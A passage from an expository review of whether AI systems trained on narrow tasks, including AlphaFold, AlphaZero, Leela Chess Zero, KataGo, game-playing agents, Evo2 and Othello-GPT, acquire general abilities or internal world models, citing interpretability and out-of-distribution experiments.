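| A random 1% of the relatives, about 47 sequences on average | Overall fold still accurate |
| Ten relatives chosen at random | Accuracy close to that with the full alignment |
| Ten relatives more than 80% identical to the protein | Little better than no alignment |
| Up to 100 sequences from unrelated proteins | No better than no alignment |

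Ten sequences are far too few to show reliably which positions change together. Feldman and Skolnick suggest that a few varied related sequences are enough to activate information about structure already stored in the weights. That information could be a catalogue of folds, an energy function, or a mixture.

Researchers also examined AlphaFold 3 with probes, which are simple linear formulas fitted to read a property from a network's internal numbers. A probe on the pair representation accounted for 31% of the variation in distances between residues at an early stage and 47% by the end, so the network gradually builds an explicit representation of the protein's geometry. The researchers then transplanted the final pair representation of a protein that AlphaFold 3 had predicted almost perfectly into its processing of unrelated, poorly predicted proteins. The network's distance estimates became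 much more certain, which shows that its certainty follows from the pair representation even when that representation belongs to another protein.

### Proteins with two folds

Some proteins switch between two different folds. An energy function for such a protein would need a minimum at each fold, and a small change in sequence or surroundings could determine which is lower. A predictor that relied on fold recognition would tend to give closely related proteins the same fold.

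Feldman and Skolnick collected 46 pairs of proteins with very similar sequences but different measured folds in one region. AlphaFold 3 predicted nearly the same shape for both members of a pair. In the region where the measured folds differ, the two predictions were only 2.0 Å apart on average, but they were 7.4 Å from the measured structures. Confidence was somewhat lower in these regions, 77 compared with 82 elsewhere, so the network did detect something unusual about them. Removing the alignment made the two predictions differ more but also made them less accurate.

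Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick mutated 15 fold-switching proteins at the residues that experiments have linked to the switch. AlphaFold 3 mostly kept predicting the original fold until they had changed about 40% of the sequence.

KaiB, a protein in the internal clock of certain bacteria, is particularly hard to reconcile with the energy account. AlphaFold 2 consistently predicts its switched state instead of its ground state, the unusual fold it normally has. Mehta's method of damaging the network, which revealed an orderly unfolding of ubiquitin, did not recover the ground state in any of the network's five versions.

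### Accurate in the valleys

The two bodies of evidence are compatible if AlphaFold's energy function is accurate near the structures it was trained on and inaccurate elsewhere. Walker, Fujimura and colleagues (2025), in *Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins*, call it "an inaccurate energy function" that is nevertheless useful. They cite Timothy Duignan's proposal that the function must have the same low points as the true energy, because the training set is full of low-energy structures, but will differ from the true energy higher up.

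A measured structure shows the network where the energy has a low point, but not how steeply the energy rises around it, whether a second low point exists, or how much a mutation raises the energy. The network needs this information to handle ruined binding sites, fold switching and harmful mutations. In the same way, the functions x² and x⁴ both have their lowest point at x = 0, so that location alone is not enough to tell them apart, although at x = 3 one equals 9 and the other 81.

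This reading fits most of the results, and I find it more plausible than either extreme. Its weakness is that an energy function that works only near known structures can be hard to tell apart from a measure of resemblance to them. Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick found some support for resemblance. AlphaFold 3's confidence in single-chain proteins had a correlation of 0.39 with each protein's resemblance to its best match in the older archive. Resemblance therefore accounts for only about 15% of the variation in confidence (0.39 squared).

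A better experiment would combine the two approaches by giving AlphaFold a heavily mutated sequence, the original structure as a template and no alignment, then scoring the match as Roney and Ovchinnikov did. If the score fell sharply, the network would have learned that the sequence no longer suits the structure, and the alignment would normally be overriding that knowledge. If the score stayed high, that would be strong evidence against the energy account.

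### Binding, design and the edge of the domain

AlphaFold is useful for tasks other than the one it was trained on. Walker and colleagues used AlphaFold 2 to predict which protein fragments bind to LC8, a small protein with many partners. With suitable thresholds on its confidence scores, it wrongly accepted 8% of the fragments that do not bind and missed 20% of those that do. The scores also tracked binding strength, explaining about 61% of the variation among fragments with the most typical binding motif and 29% among the rest.

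Protein design reverses structure prediction by starting from a shape and looking for a sequence that will fold into it. Roney and Ovchinnikov adjusted sequences until AlphaFold scored them as a good match for a given backbone. On average, 29% of the residues matched the natural protein's, about as many as with energy-based design software. Several newer design programs also follow AlphaFold's gradients, which indicate how to change the sequence slightly to improve the prediction. Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick warn that these gradients carry little information if the predicted structure barely changes with the sequence. This may be one reason some confidently predicted designs fail in the laboratory.

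Predicting mutation effects is the weakest of these uses, as expected from the valley account. Feldman and colleagues recommend checking AlphaFold 3's predictions against those of ESMFold and of programs trained on measured stability. The stability-trained programs learned from energy differences, which a collection of finished structures leaves out.

Narrow training on structures produced transfer, but only to other questions about molecules. Part of the reason, according to King (2026) in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, is that people choose a predictive model's problem, input and output format, data and measure of success. AlphaFold accepts only descriptions of molecules, and its training never rewarded it for representing anything else. Even if a test with new inputs and outputs revealed a wider knowledge of geometry, some of the credit would belong to its designers, who built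 in the rule that distances must be consistent.

General systems can take up protein folding more easily than protein-structure predictors can take up other tasks. *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested whether general-purpose coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, can predict protein structures. The agents did reasonably well when they could consult databases of sequences and structures, and much worse when they could not. Their breadth let them attempt the task, but like AlphaFold they relied heavily on existing data about evolved proteins and laboratory measurements of them.

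## Does mastering a board game produce anything beyond the game?

AlphaFold learned from a limited stock of measured structures, but a game engine can generate as many examples as it needs by playing against itself, and can keep improving until it is far stronger than any person. Some early AI researchers expected that a machine this strong would have to be intelligent in a much broader sense. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote one of the first chess programs, suggested that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would be generally intelligent, and might get bored with chess and ask to talk about poetry.

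Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997 refuted that guess, because Deep Blue could do nothing except play chess. It had two main parts, an arrangement that Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, traces to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. An evaluation function gives each position a score, and a search function looks ahead through possible moves and replies. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the score in engines of this type as a weighted sum:

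v(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + …

Each φ is a feature of the position s, such as the pieces on the board or the safety of the king, and each w is the weight of that feature. The search assumes that both sides play their best. Suppose the opponent's possible replies to one move lead to scores of +3 or −5, and the replies to another lead to +1 or 0. The program chooses the second move, because the opponent would answer the first with the reply that leads to −5.

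Grandmasters helped devise Deep Blue's features and engineers tuned the weights, so most of its understanding of chess came from people. Deep Blue therefore left open the possibility that a machine that learned chess by itself would also learn something more general. AlphaZero is a better test of that.

### How AlphaZero learns

AlphaZero replaces the handmade evaluation with a neural network that starts from random weights θ. The network takes in a position s and gives two outputs:

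(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here p is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move, and v is the expected result on a scale from −1 (a loss) to +1 (a win).

Before each move, AlphaZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many continuations from the current position. The search favors moves to which the network assigns a high probability, that have led to good positions so far, and that it has not yet tried often. When it reaches a new position, the network estimates the position's value, and the search uses this estimate to update the averages for the moves that led there. The search then returns π, a new set of move probabilities based on how often it tried each move.

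AlphaZero chooses moves for both sides in this way until the game ends with a result z of −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − Σ πₐ log pₐ + c‖θ‖²

where the sum runs over the possible moves a. The first term penalises a wrong forecast of the result. The second is a cross-entropy, like the loss of a language model, with the search's preferences in place of the token that came next. The last is a small penalty on large weights.

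For example, suppose the network gave a position the value 0.2 and the player to move went on to win. The first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. If the network gave three legal moves probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the search gave them 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the second term is about 0.99 with natural logarithms. It would fall to about 0.80 if the network's probabilities matched those from the search.

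Searching usually finds better moves than the network would choose without it, so the network improves by imitating the search. The improved network then guides a better search. This cycle uses no human games, but the developers supply the rules, which the search needs to compute the position after each move.

AlphaZero overtook the chess engine Stockfish after four hours of training, with 5,000 specialised processors generating games. In a 100-game match it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. Scientific American reports a 1,000-game match in which AlphaZero won 155 and lost six. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million, so its evaluation of positions must have made up for searching far fewer of them. During training it discovered all twelve of the openings people play most often.

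### One method, separate networks

Silver and colleagues used the same method to master chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. They kept the network design and nearly all the settings the same, changing only the amount of random exploration to suit the number of legal moves. But they trained a separate network for each game, with its own way of encoding the board and the moves, so the chess network cannot take a Go position as input.

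Scientific American described AlphaZero as "not limited to just one function", which is true of the algorithm but not of any network it produced. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes reusing a learning procedure from reusing trained weights. Only reusing weights could show that learning chess had taught a system something useful for Go.

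MuZero, a later system from the same company, did not need to be given the rules for its search. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, trained it to predict the consequences of its moves. One part of the network turns the board or screen into a list of numbers, called the hidden state. A second part uses this state and a possible move to predict the next hidden state and any immediate reward. A third predicts move probabilities and an expected result from the hidden state. Training rewards accurate predictions of the immediate rewards, move probabilities and results over five steps, but does not require the hidden state to describe the board itself.

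MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. In Go, its learned model supported searches of up to 10 seconds as well as a perfect simulator did, although training had used searches of about 0.1 seconds. The same method beat the previous best system in 42 of 57 Atari video games. Schrittwieser and colleagues showed that a network trained on a narrow objective can learn how a game works, not only how to play it well. Like AlphaZero, however, MuZero learned each game from scratch.

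### What the networks represent

A network could play well by learning a huge number of unrelated tricks, or by learning ideas that apply to many positions. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) used probes to look for human chess concepts inside AlphaZero's network, such as passed pawns, piece mobility and king safety.

Probes trained on AlphaZero's internal activations could recover many human chess concepts, often more accurately than probes trained on the raw board position, so the network was computing relevant information. Many concepts appeared at about the same early point in training, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was also changing rapidly. At first the value of the pieces accounted for most of its evaluation. King safety and mobility became important later, and a second training run followed a very similar course. AlphaZero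 was trained without human games, so it can't have copied these ideas from people. However, the probes show only a correlation, and a network may contain information that it doesn't use.

AlphaZero also developed concepts that people lacked. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap (2023)* describes features of its games that do not appear in human play, and a method for extracting some of them as sets of example positions. Four top grandmasters studied these positions in a test of whether people could understand and apply the concepts. So some of what AlphaZero learned may have transferred to people, but it was still knowledge about chess.

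Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's principles, provides stronger evidence about how such a network chooses its moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues removed Leela's search and studied the network alone. It still played at a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess. They asked whether the network had learned to look ahead within the single pass it makes through a position.

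Leela's network keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can test where it stores information. Jenner and colleagues took puzzles with one winning move and altered each position slightly so that the answer changed. They then ran the network on the original position, but replaced one square's numbers with those from the altered position. If the probability the network gave the winning move fell sharply, that square's numbers must have held information used to choose the move.

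The network's choice of move depended on the square where the player's next piece would land and also on the square where the player would move a turn later, after the opponent's reply. Interfering with that later square in one of the middle layers reduced the odds of the right move by an amount that would take a 50% probability down to 13%. The largest effect among the other squares was much smaller. A probe could also read off the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. One component carried information back from the later move to the immediate one, and removing a single connection there, out of about 1.5 million, seriously impaired the network's play in more than a tenth of the puzzles.

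These results are hard to explain if Leela only recognises familiar patterns, because the interventions changed its choices. But from 900,000 puzzles, Jenner and colleagues selected about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. In 83% of these, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, often because the player had sacrificed a piece there. The findings therefore show only that Leela sometimes looks ahead.

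*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found traces of future moves in the chess network Leela, up to the seventh in a sequence counting both players' moves, though the probe for the seventh was only slightly better than chance. Leela also processed alternative lines of play. When Cruz disturbed the squares involved in one good line, the network often switched to another. But the look-ahead mechanism depended heavily on the type of position. The component that mattered most for sacrifices contributed little to some other puzzles, and it behaved differently when checkmate was near.

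Look-ahead in a chess network is some distance from a general ability to plan. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 components that follow knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves, and found evidence that the network uses them to work out what a future move would do. The look-ahead seems to depend partly on how chess pieces move, so it isn't obvious how another task could use it.

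### Unfamiliar positions and altered rules

Testing a network on situations unlike those in its training data should help show whether it has learned rules or memorised situations. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network with 270 million weights on about 525 million positions from online games to predict the move that Stockfish rated best. The network did not search ahead, was not given the rules, and could choose illegal moves.

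The researchers removed from the chess network's training data every position in which a player had more pieces of one kind than at the start of the game, such as three white queens, or had two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such positions can arise in real games when a pawn reaches the far end of the board and turns into another piece. The researchers then tested the network on these positions and on stranger ones.

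| Type of position | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | Among Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test positions | 100% | 56% | 94% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 71% | 97% |
| Puzzles with unfamiliar sets of pieces | 99.6% | 68% | 93% |
| Extra pieces of one kind | 97% | 30% | 43% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 98% | 31% | 50% |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96% | 23% | 89% |
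| Up to 4 rooks and 15 knights against a lone king | 90% | 2% | 14% |

The network had clearly learned more than a list of positions. A knight moves the same way whether a player has two or fifteen, and the network mostly applied that rule on boards with more knights than it had ever seen. All its mistakes in the unfamiliar puzzles were subtle ones that involved moving a pinned piece, which is illegal because it exposes the player's own king. The network avoided this error in 338 of 342 positions with a pinned piece.

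The network found good moves much less reliably than legal ones. A move that differs from Stockfish's choice is not always a mistake, though. A starting position has several good moves, while each puzzle has only one, which helps explain why the network's score on the shuffled starts is low for matching Stockfish's first choice but high for matching one of its top ten. In the most extreme positions, White's advantage is so large that many moves probably win. Even so, the network picked one of Stockfish's ten best moves in those positions only 14% of the time, which shows very little ability to play with fifteen knights.

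The results were similar in whole games. Chess960 shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns, which makes memorised openings useless. In Chess960, 99.4% of the network's moves were legal, and its Lichess rating was 1571, compared with 1550 in standard chess. Against five weakened versions of Stockfish, however, it came third of six in standard chess and fifth in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human players on Lichess also rely on familiar patterns, so they get weaker in Chess960 as the network does, whereas Stockfish searches both variants in the same way.

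Horde changes the goal as well. White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. The network still made legal moves 96% of the time, but its rating fell to 1178, better than only 8.4% of players, and it finished last in the tournament. It won 76 of 250 games as Black and 31 of 250 as White. Black has an ordinary army, and capturing pieces is usually a good idea in standard chess too, so some of what the network had learned still helped.

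Legg and Hutter expected that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be formidable but Deep Blue would be useless without human help. This network falls between the two, because it kept playing legally without help but did not adapt to what the new game required. It had learned by imitation and could not search, so an engine using AlphaZero's method might do better, particularly if someone gave its search the new rules.

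### A blind spot in superhuman Go

Engines trained by self-play have a weakness even when the rules are unchanged. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go engine, learns much as AlphaZero does. Wang and colleagues had earlier trained a second program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that this attacker won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo, although its play was otherwise weak.

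In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group and then surrounds the ring. KataGo misjudges how much danger the ring is in and loses it. Human experts can carry out the same attack, and novices can learn to defend against it from a simple explanation.

KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions with such rings. The retrained engine never lost to the original attacker. But when Tseng and colleagues trained the attacker further, using 8% of the computing power used for the defence, its win rate rose from zero to as much as 92%. A later attacker won 56% of games against a May 2024 version of KataGo, even when KataGo examined 65,536 continuations before each move. Another attacker made KataGo give away two stones for no reason, which shows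 that KataGo had weaknesses besides the rings.

Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence did not solve the problem either. The final KataGo resisted almost all the earlier attackers, but a new one beat it in 81% of games after less than 5% as much training. Tseng and colleagues trained a professional-level engine with a different kind of neural network, the kind used in language models, but it was vulnerable to the same attack.

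Self-play may explain why the Go engine KataGo misjudges groups of stones that form a ring. An engine that plays only copies of itself never faces a plan it would not think of, so both sides can share the same mistake for millions of games. Self-play provides unlimited data, but only from positions that the engine's own style of play produces. KataGo seems to have learned a shortcut for judging whether a group is safe, which works in almost every game between strong players but fails on these rings.

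No human champion has had to face an opponent that practised against a frozen copy of them, as KataGo did. Attackers also won less often as KataGo searched more, so the defences and extra computation did help. But KataGo learned to handle particular versions of the ring and remained vulnerable to slight variations, whereas a person who has understood one ring can recognise others.

### Agents that play many games

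Training on many games, rather than one, might produce abilities that carry over to a new game. Julian Togelius of New York University notes in NYU Tandon's *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3* that earlier attempts to build multi-game systems had not succeeded. DeepMind's Gato (2022) did handle Atari games, robot control and conversation with one set of weights, but Luo and colleagues point out that performing many trained tasks is different from succeeding at a new game.

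AdA (2023) came closer to that test. DeepMind trained it by reinforcement learning on an enormous family of automatically generated tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world. It could then solve new tasks from the same family within a few attempts, without any change to its weights. The tasks had different goals and rules but shared the same world and controls.

Google DeepMind's SIMA agents play commercial video games from the screen, with a keyboard and mouse, following instructions such as "gather wood". The company reported that the first version, tested on a game left out of its training, performed about 90% as well as an agent trained only on that game (Google DeepMind, 2024). In a harder test, using a version of Minecraft, the same agent completed only two of 50 types of task, while SIMA 2, which is built on the language model Gemini, completed 26 at least some of the time (SIMA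 Team, 2025). People who had played other video games but not this one also struggled at first, succeeding on about 19% of a sample of the tasks at their first attempt, but they learned the game within two or three tasks.

Neither game training nor general knowledge was enough alone. The first SIMA was trained extensively on games but had little general knowledge, and it did poorly in the new games. Gemini without game training had broad general knowledge but completed only 3% to 7% of tasks, depending on its size, even in the games SIMA 2 was trained on. SIMA 2 had both, so its progress can't be credited to game training alone. Minecraft is also a common subject on the web, so Gemini already had some knowledge of it before any game training.

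In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) measured the contribution of games more directly. They trained a network with no language input on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games, leaving one game out. They then trained it a little on that game and compared it with an identical network trained from scratch. In a three-dimensional role-playing game, the earlier training produced relative improvements in success of 52% at combat and 25% at navigation, but only 5% at tasks specific to that game. The average benefit was also smaller for a game in a less common style.

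Judging by these numbers, a network seems to transfer what games have in common, such as moving a character and dodging blows, and has to learn the rest again. Luo and colleagues describe a supporting experiment with 120 training runs, in which practice with the controls helped across many game worlds, but later gains were confined to the training worlds and closely related ones. *Game-TARS (2025)* reports near-human or better scores in most of the unseen web games it tested, though it counts the best of at least five attempts. Overall, the evidence fits the breadth view better than the idea that one sufficiently demanding game would be enough.

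### Beyond the board

Chess and Go networks still apply the rules they have learned in positions far from their training, and they keep some of their strategy. Researchers have not found such a network using what it learned on a task outside board games. Such abilities could still exist, since a network's inputs and outputs would hide many of them. But the structures researchers have identified inside these networks, such as representations of king safety and components that follow a knight's moves, give little reason to expect any.

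Training on games can reduce ability elsewhere. After its game training, SIMA 2 scored lower than the original Gemini, with relative drops of about 15% in competition mathematics, 20% in science and 8% in programming. The SIMA Team calls these losses minor, and they came from learning to control video game characters rather than to play a strategy game. Language models may respond differently to games they play in words. *Stratagem (2026)* reports gains in mathematics from self-play, but its models had already learned from large amounts of text.

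Research on board games influenced other fields through the people who did it. In *From Atari to EVE Online*, Google DeepMind's account of its games research, Moufarek and Bolton (2026) credit this work with foundations that AlphaFold later applied to proteins. The researchers carried over their methods and experience but trained a new network on new data. Newell, Shaw and Simon were right that a successful chess machine would reveal something important, but its generality lay in a learning method that people could apply to other problems.

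## What next-token prediction teaches, on text and on other sequences

AlphaZero's method requires training a new network for each game, whereas a language model can often learn a new task from a few examples in its input, without further training. Researchers disagree about whether this in-context learning comes from human language or from the objective. Next-token prediction works on any sequence, including DNA, lists of chess moves and the positions of planets, so experiments can test this by keeping the objective and changing the data.

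### Learning from examples in the input

This prompt contains three worked examples and a question:

sea: 3, window: 6, garden: 6, ox:

Given a prompt that pairs words with their letter counts and ends with "ox", a capable language model continues with 2 without being told the task. If the next prompt pairs words with their last letters, the same model will produce letters instead, with no change to its weights.

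Language models can learn a task from examples in the prompt. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", made this ability famous. A "shot" is one worked example. Until then, developers usually adapted a model to a task by training it further on thousands of labelled examples. GPT-3 could do many of the same tasks when given at most about a hundred, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text.

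Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, review the competing explanations of how this works. According to the Bayesian account, pretraining gives the model a stock of tasks, and the examples show which of them applies:

p(answer | prompt) = Σ p(task | examples) × p(answer | question, task)

where the sum runs over the tasks. Suppose there are only two candidates for the prompt above. Before any examples, letter counting has a probability of 10%, and arbitrary ratings from 1 to 10 have 90%. Letter counting predicts each number in the examples with certainty, while the ratings predict it with probability 1/10. After one example, letter counting rises to about 53%, and after three it exceeds 99%.

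Other accounts hold that the model learns something new as it reads. In one of them, the network carries out a process like gradient descent, the method of adjusting weights in training, but on its internal numbers. Take a linear rule whose weights start at zero, and adjust it once to fit the examples (xᵢ, yᵢ). Its prediction for a new input x is then

ŷ = η Σ yᵢ (xᵢ · x)

where η is the size of the step. This is a sum of the examples' answers, weighted by how closely each example resembles the new input. Attention, the operation that language models use to combine information from earlier in a text, can compute sums of this kind. A third account credits circuits that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. If "Anna Keller" has appeared once, such a circuit will predict "Keller" after the next "Anna".

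These accounts can all be partly right. Some of the evidence comes from networks trained specifically on sets of worked examples, and Breslow and colleagues consider their behavior a different phenomenon from that of pretrained language models. One such network learned linear functions and cosines but failed when a task combined them, whereas pretrained language models handle a much wider range of tasks.

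### The same objective on DNA

Several researchers have traced in-context learning to properties of text. Lists and tables repeat one format with different contents, sentences combine familiar parts in new ways, and a rare word tends to recur soon after it first appears. If only language has such properties, training on other sequences should not produce in-context learning.

To test this, Breslow and colleagues used Evo2, a family of models trained mainly to predict the next nucleotide (A, C, G or T) in DNA. They compared it with Qwen3 language models that had not been post-trained. The largest models they tested, Evo2 with 40 billion weights and Qwen3 with 14 billion, took broadly similar amounts of computing power to train.

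Breslow and colleagues needed tasks that could be written in a four-letter alphabet, so they made 100 rules that each turn one string of eight bits into another. For example, "flip every bit, then set the left half to zero" turns 01011100 into 00000011. For Evo2, they replaced 0 and 1 with two random nucleotides. If A replaces 0 and C replaces 1, the example above turns ACACCCAA into AAAAAACC. For Qwen3, they used two random digits instead. Each prompt contained between 1 and 128 examples of a rule, followed by a new input.

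Accuracy in both families rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of examples. With many examples, both families did better than always guessing the most frequent output in the prompt, a strategy that did not improve with more examples.

| Rule, after 128 examples | Evo2, 40 billion weights | Qwen3, 14 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all 100 rules | Just over 40% | Nearly 35% |
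| Copy the input | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| Flip every bit | 62.5% | 0% |
| Flip every bit, then set the left half to zero | 87.5% | 25% |
| Copy the last bit to every position, then shift right | 50% | 100% |

The comparison doesn't show that DNA is better training data than text. Each figure for a single rule comes from only eight trials, and the format probably favoured Evo2, which was trained entirely on long strings of a few symbols. Qwen3 copies inputs easily when arrows and line breaks separate the examples. Its scores rose sharply when Breslow and colleagues used actual 0s and 1s, but its training text had included exercises with bits.

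The Evo2 result shows that in-context learning can arise without human language. Genomes do not contain the secondhand knowledge found in text, so the ability does not depend on it. This favours the view that the training objective accounts for much of the ability, but the data still matter. Genomes are full of repeated and slightly altered sequences, and Breslow and colleagues allow that DNA and language may share the statistical property responsible. The ability also did not make Evo2 general. After 128 examples, it still failed on more than half of the trials, even though a short computer program can express the rules.

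### A board inside Othello-GPT

Besides learning patterns in the prompt through in-context learning, a next-token predictor might learn the rules that produced its training data. Board games are convenient for testing this because researchers know the rules exactly.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of Othello made up of random legal moves. In Othello, players take turns to place discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips the opposing discs that it traps in a line between two of the player's own. Each training game was a list of squares, and the model learned to predict the next square. It was given neither the rules nor a picture of the board, so it had to learn from these lists which squares are neighbours.

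In new games, Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. Memorisation cannot explain this, because when Li and colleagues trained another copy without any games that opened on the square C5, a quarter of all possible games, its error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read the state of each square (empty, black or white) from the network's internal numbers. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, while more flexible probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer. The same kind of flexible probe was wrong about 26% of the time on an untrained network, so training had put the information there and the probe was not working out the board by itself. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, later found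 that linear probes do work if they classify each disc by whether it belongs to the player about to move, instead of by its colour.

A network can contain information without using it, so Li and colleagues also changed the network's internal numbers until the probe's output showed a different colour for one disc, then let the network finish its computation. If the network used its representation of the board, it should predict the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, its predictions differed from the correct set by an average of 0.12 moves, compared with 2.68 without the change. The method worked even for positions that no legal game can reach, with an average error of 0.06.

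Othello-GPT therefore has an internal model of the board and uses it to compute its moves. This is strong evidence against the claim that next-token predictors learn only superficial patterns. But the evidence comes from a small world with exact rules, and from 20 million games that sampled that world evenly.

### Good directions from an impossible map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks on routes through Manhattan, written as lists of directions such as east, then north. The routes connected the start and end points of real taxi rides. Some networks learned from the shortest routes, some from routes that were shortest under simulated traffic, and some from random walks.

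All the networks seemed to have learned the map. Nearly every turn they predicted was possible, and a probe could recover the current intersection more than 90% of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time when asked to connect two points that had not occurred together in training.

A driver who reaches an intersection by two different routes can continue in the same ways from either. But the network trained on shortest routes treated such pairs consistently in only 10% of cases, and the one trained on random walks in 50%. Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. The map needed streets with impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. When they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors could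 not explain the distortion.

They next forced the networks off course by replacing some of their turns with other possible ones:

| Training routes | No detours | Detours at 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Shortest routes under simulated traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

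The percentages are the share of routes that remained valid. The shortest routes in training averaged about 40 tokens, so detours at 1% of turns would affect about a third of them. The network failed on almost a third, which suggests that a single detour usually caused a failure.

All three networks had the same objective, and the one trained on random walks, the most varied routes, coped best. The breadth view predicts this, but that network was also larger and had about 30 times as many training sequences as the one trained on the shortest routes. The results for Othello were similar. Vafa and colleagues tested the models that Li and colleagues had trained, and found that the one trained on random games recognised when two openings led to the same board. The one trained on championship games, which were far fewer and more alike, mostly did not, and it failed as soon as the researchers forced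 unexpected moves on it.

A simplified version of Connect Four shows how a network can predict well with a poor internal model. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until all are full. A predictor that ignores the game and gives each column a probability of 1/7 has no representation of the board, yet its choice is legal in more than 99% of possible positions because columns are so rarely full. Vafa and colleagues prove that a predictor must have captured the rules completely if it is right about the possible next tokens in every situation. But it may have captured almost nothing if it is right in only 99% of situations and the rules make a difference only in the remaining 1%.

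They fix this by comparing longer continuations. Two positions in the column game may allow the same moves for the next hundred turns and differ only after that, so a test of single moves will treat them as equal. Ordinary training has a similar weakness, because it penalises a model for confusing two situations only when the text that follows happens to reveal the confusion.

Language models of the time had the same problem with logic puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle about seating three people when the clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two different sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, its judgments about which further clues were possible were consistent in only 21% of cases.

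### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's law

A predictor can also succeed with a model that is correct but too narrow. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the Sun and each planet,

F = G m₁ m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also covers falling apples and spacecraft, about which Kepler's ellipses say nothing.

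Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. The researchers then briefly trained it to predict the force on each planet of our own solar system, using 1% of the true values. It predicted the remaining values poorly.

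In a larger test, a program searched for the formula that best matched the network's predicted forces. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance. A simple method with access to the true masses and positions led to Newton's law every time, so the data were sufficient.

A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so a network that sees only positions has little information about the masses. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two true force values from each test system in the training data. Since the masses within a system are constant, the network only had to account for distance, but it still failed.

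They also ran a small test on three language models from 2025, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models received 450 positions of a planet and 10 values of the force, without being told what the values represented, and had to fill in the remaining values. Most of the results were poor, even though the models' training text includes a great deal about gravity. The test covered only five solar systems, and all three models are now old.

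*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the result of the orbit experiment to its design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token. An untrained network has no information about which bins are neighbours, and Liu and colleagues found that even the trained network had learned only roughly which positions were close together. They replaced the bins with ordinary numbers and added noise to the positions during training so that small errors would not build up.

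A network that could see 100 earlier positions then learned Kepler's description. Linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly but recovered the force less well. With only two earlier positions, the network learned Newton's description instead, and the force could be read off almost perfectly. Physics explains the difference. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + Δt² × acceleration

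and gravity determines the acceleration. A network with only two positions has to work out the acceleration, because nothing else in its input will help. One with a hundred positions can fit an ellipse and continue along it. Fitting the ellipse also gave more accurate predictions over long periods, so a network trained only to predict had good reason to prefer it.

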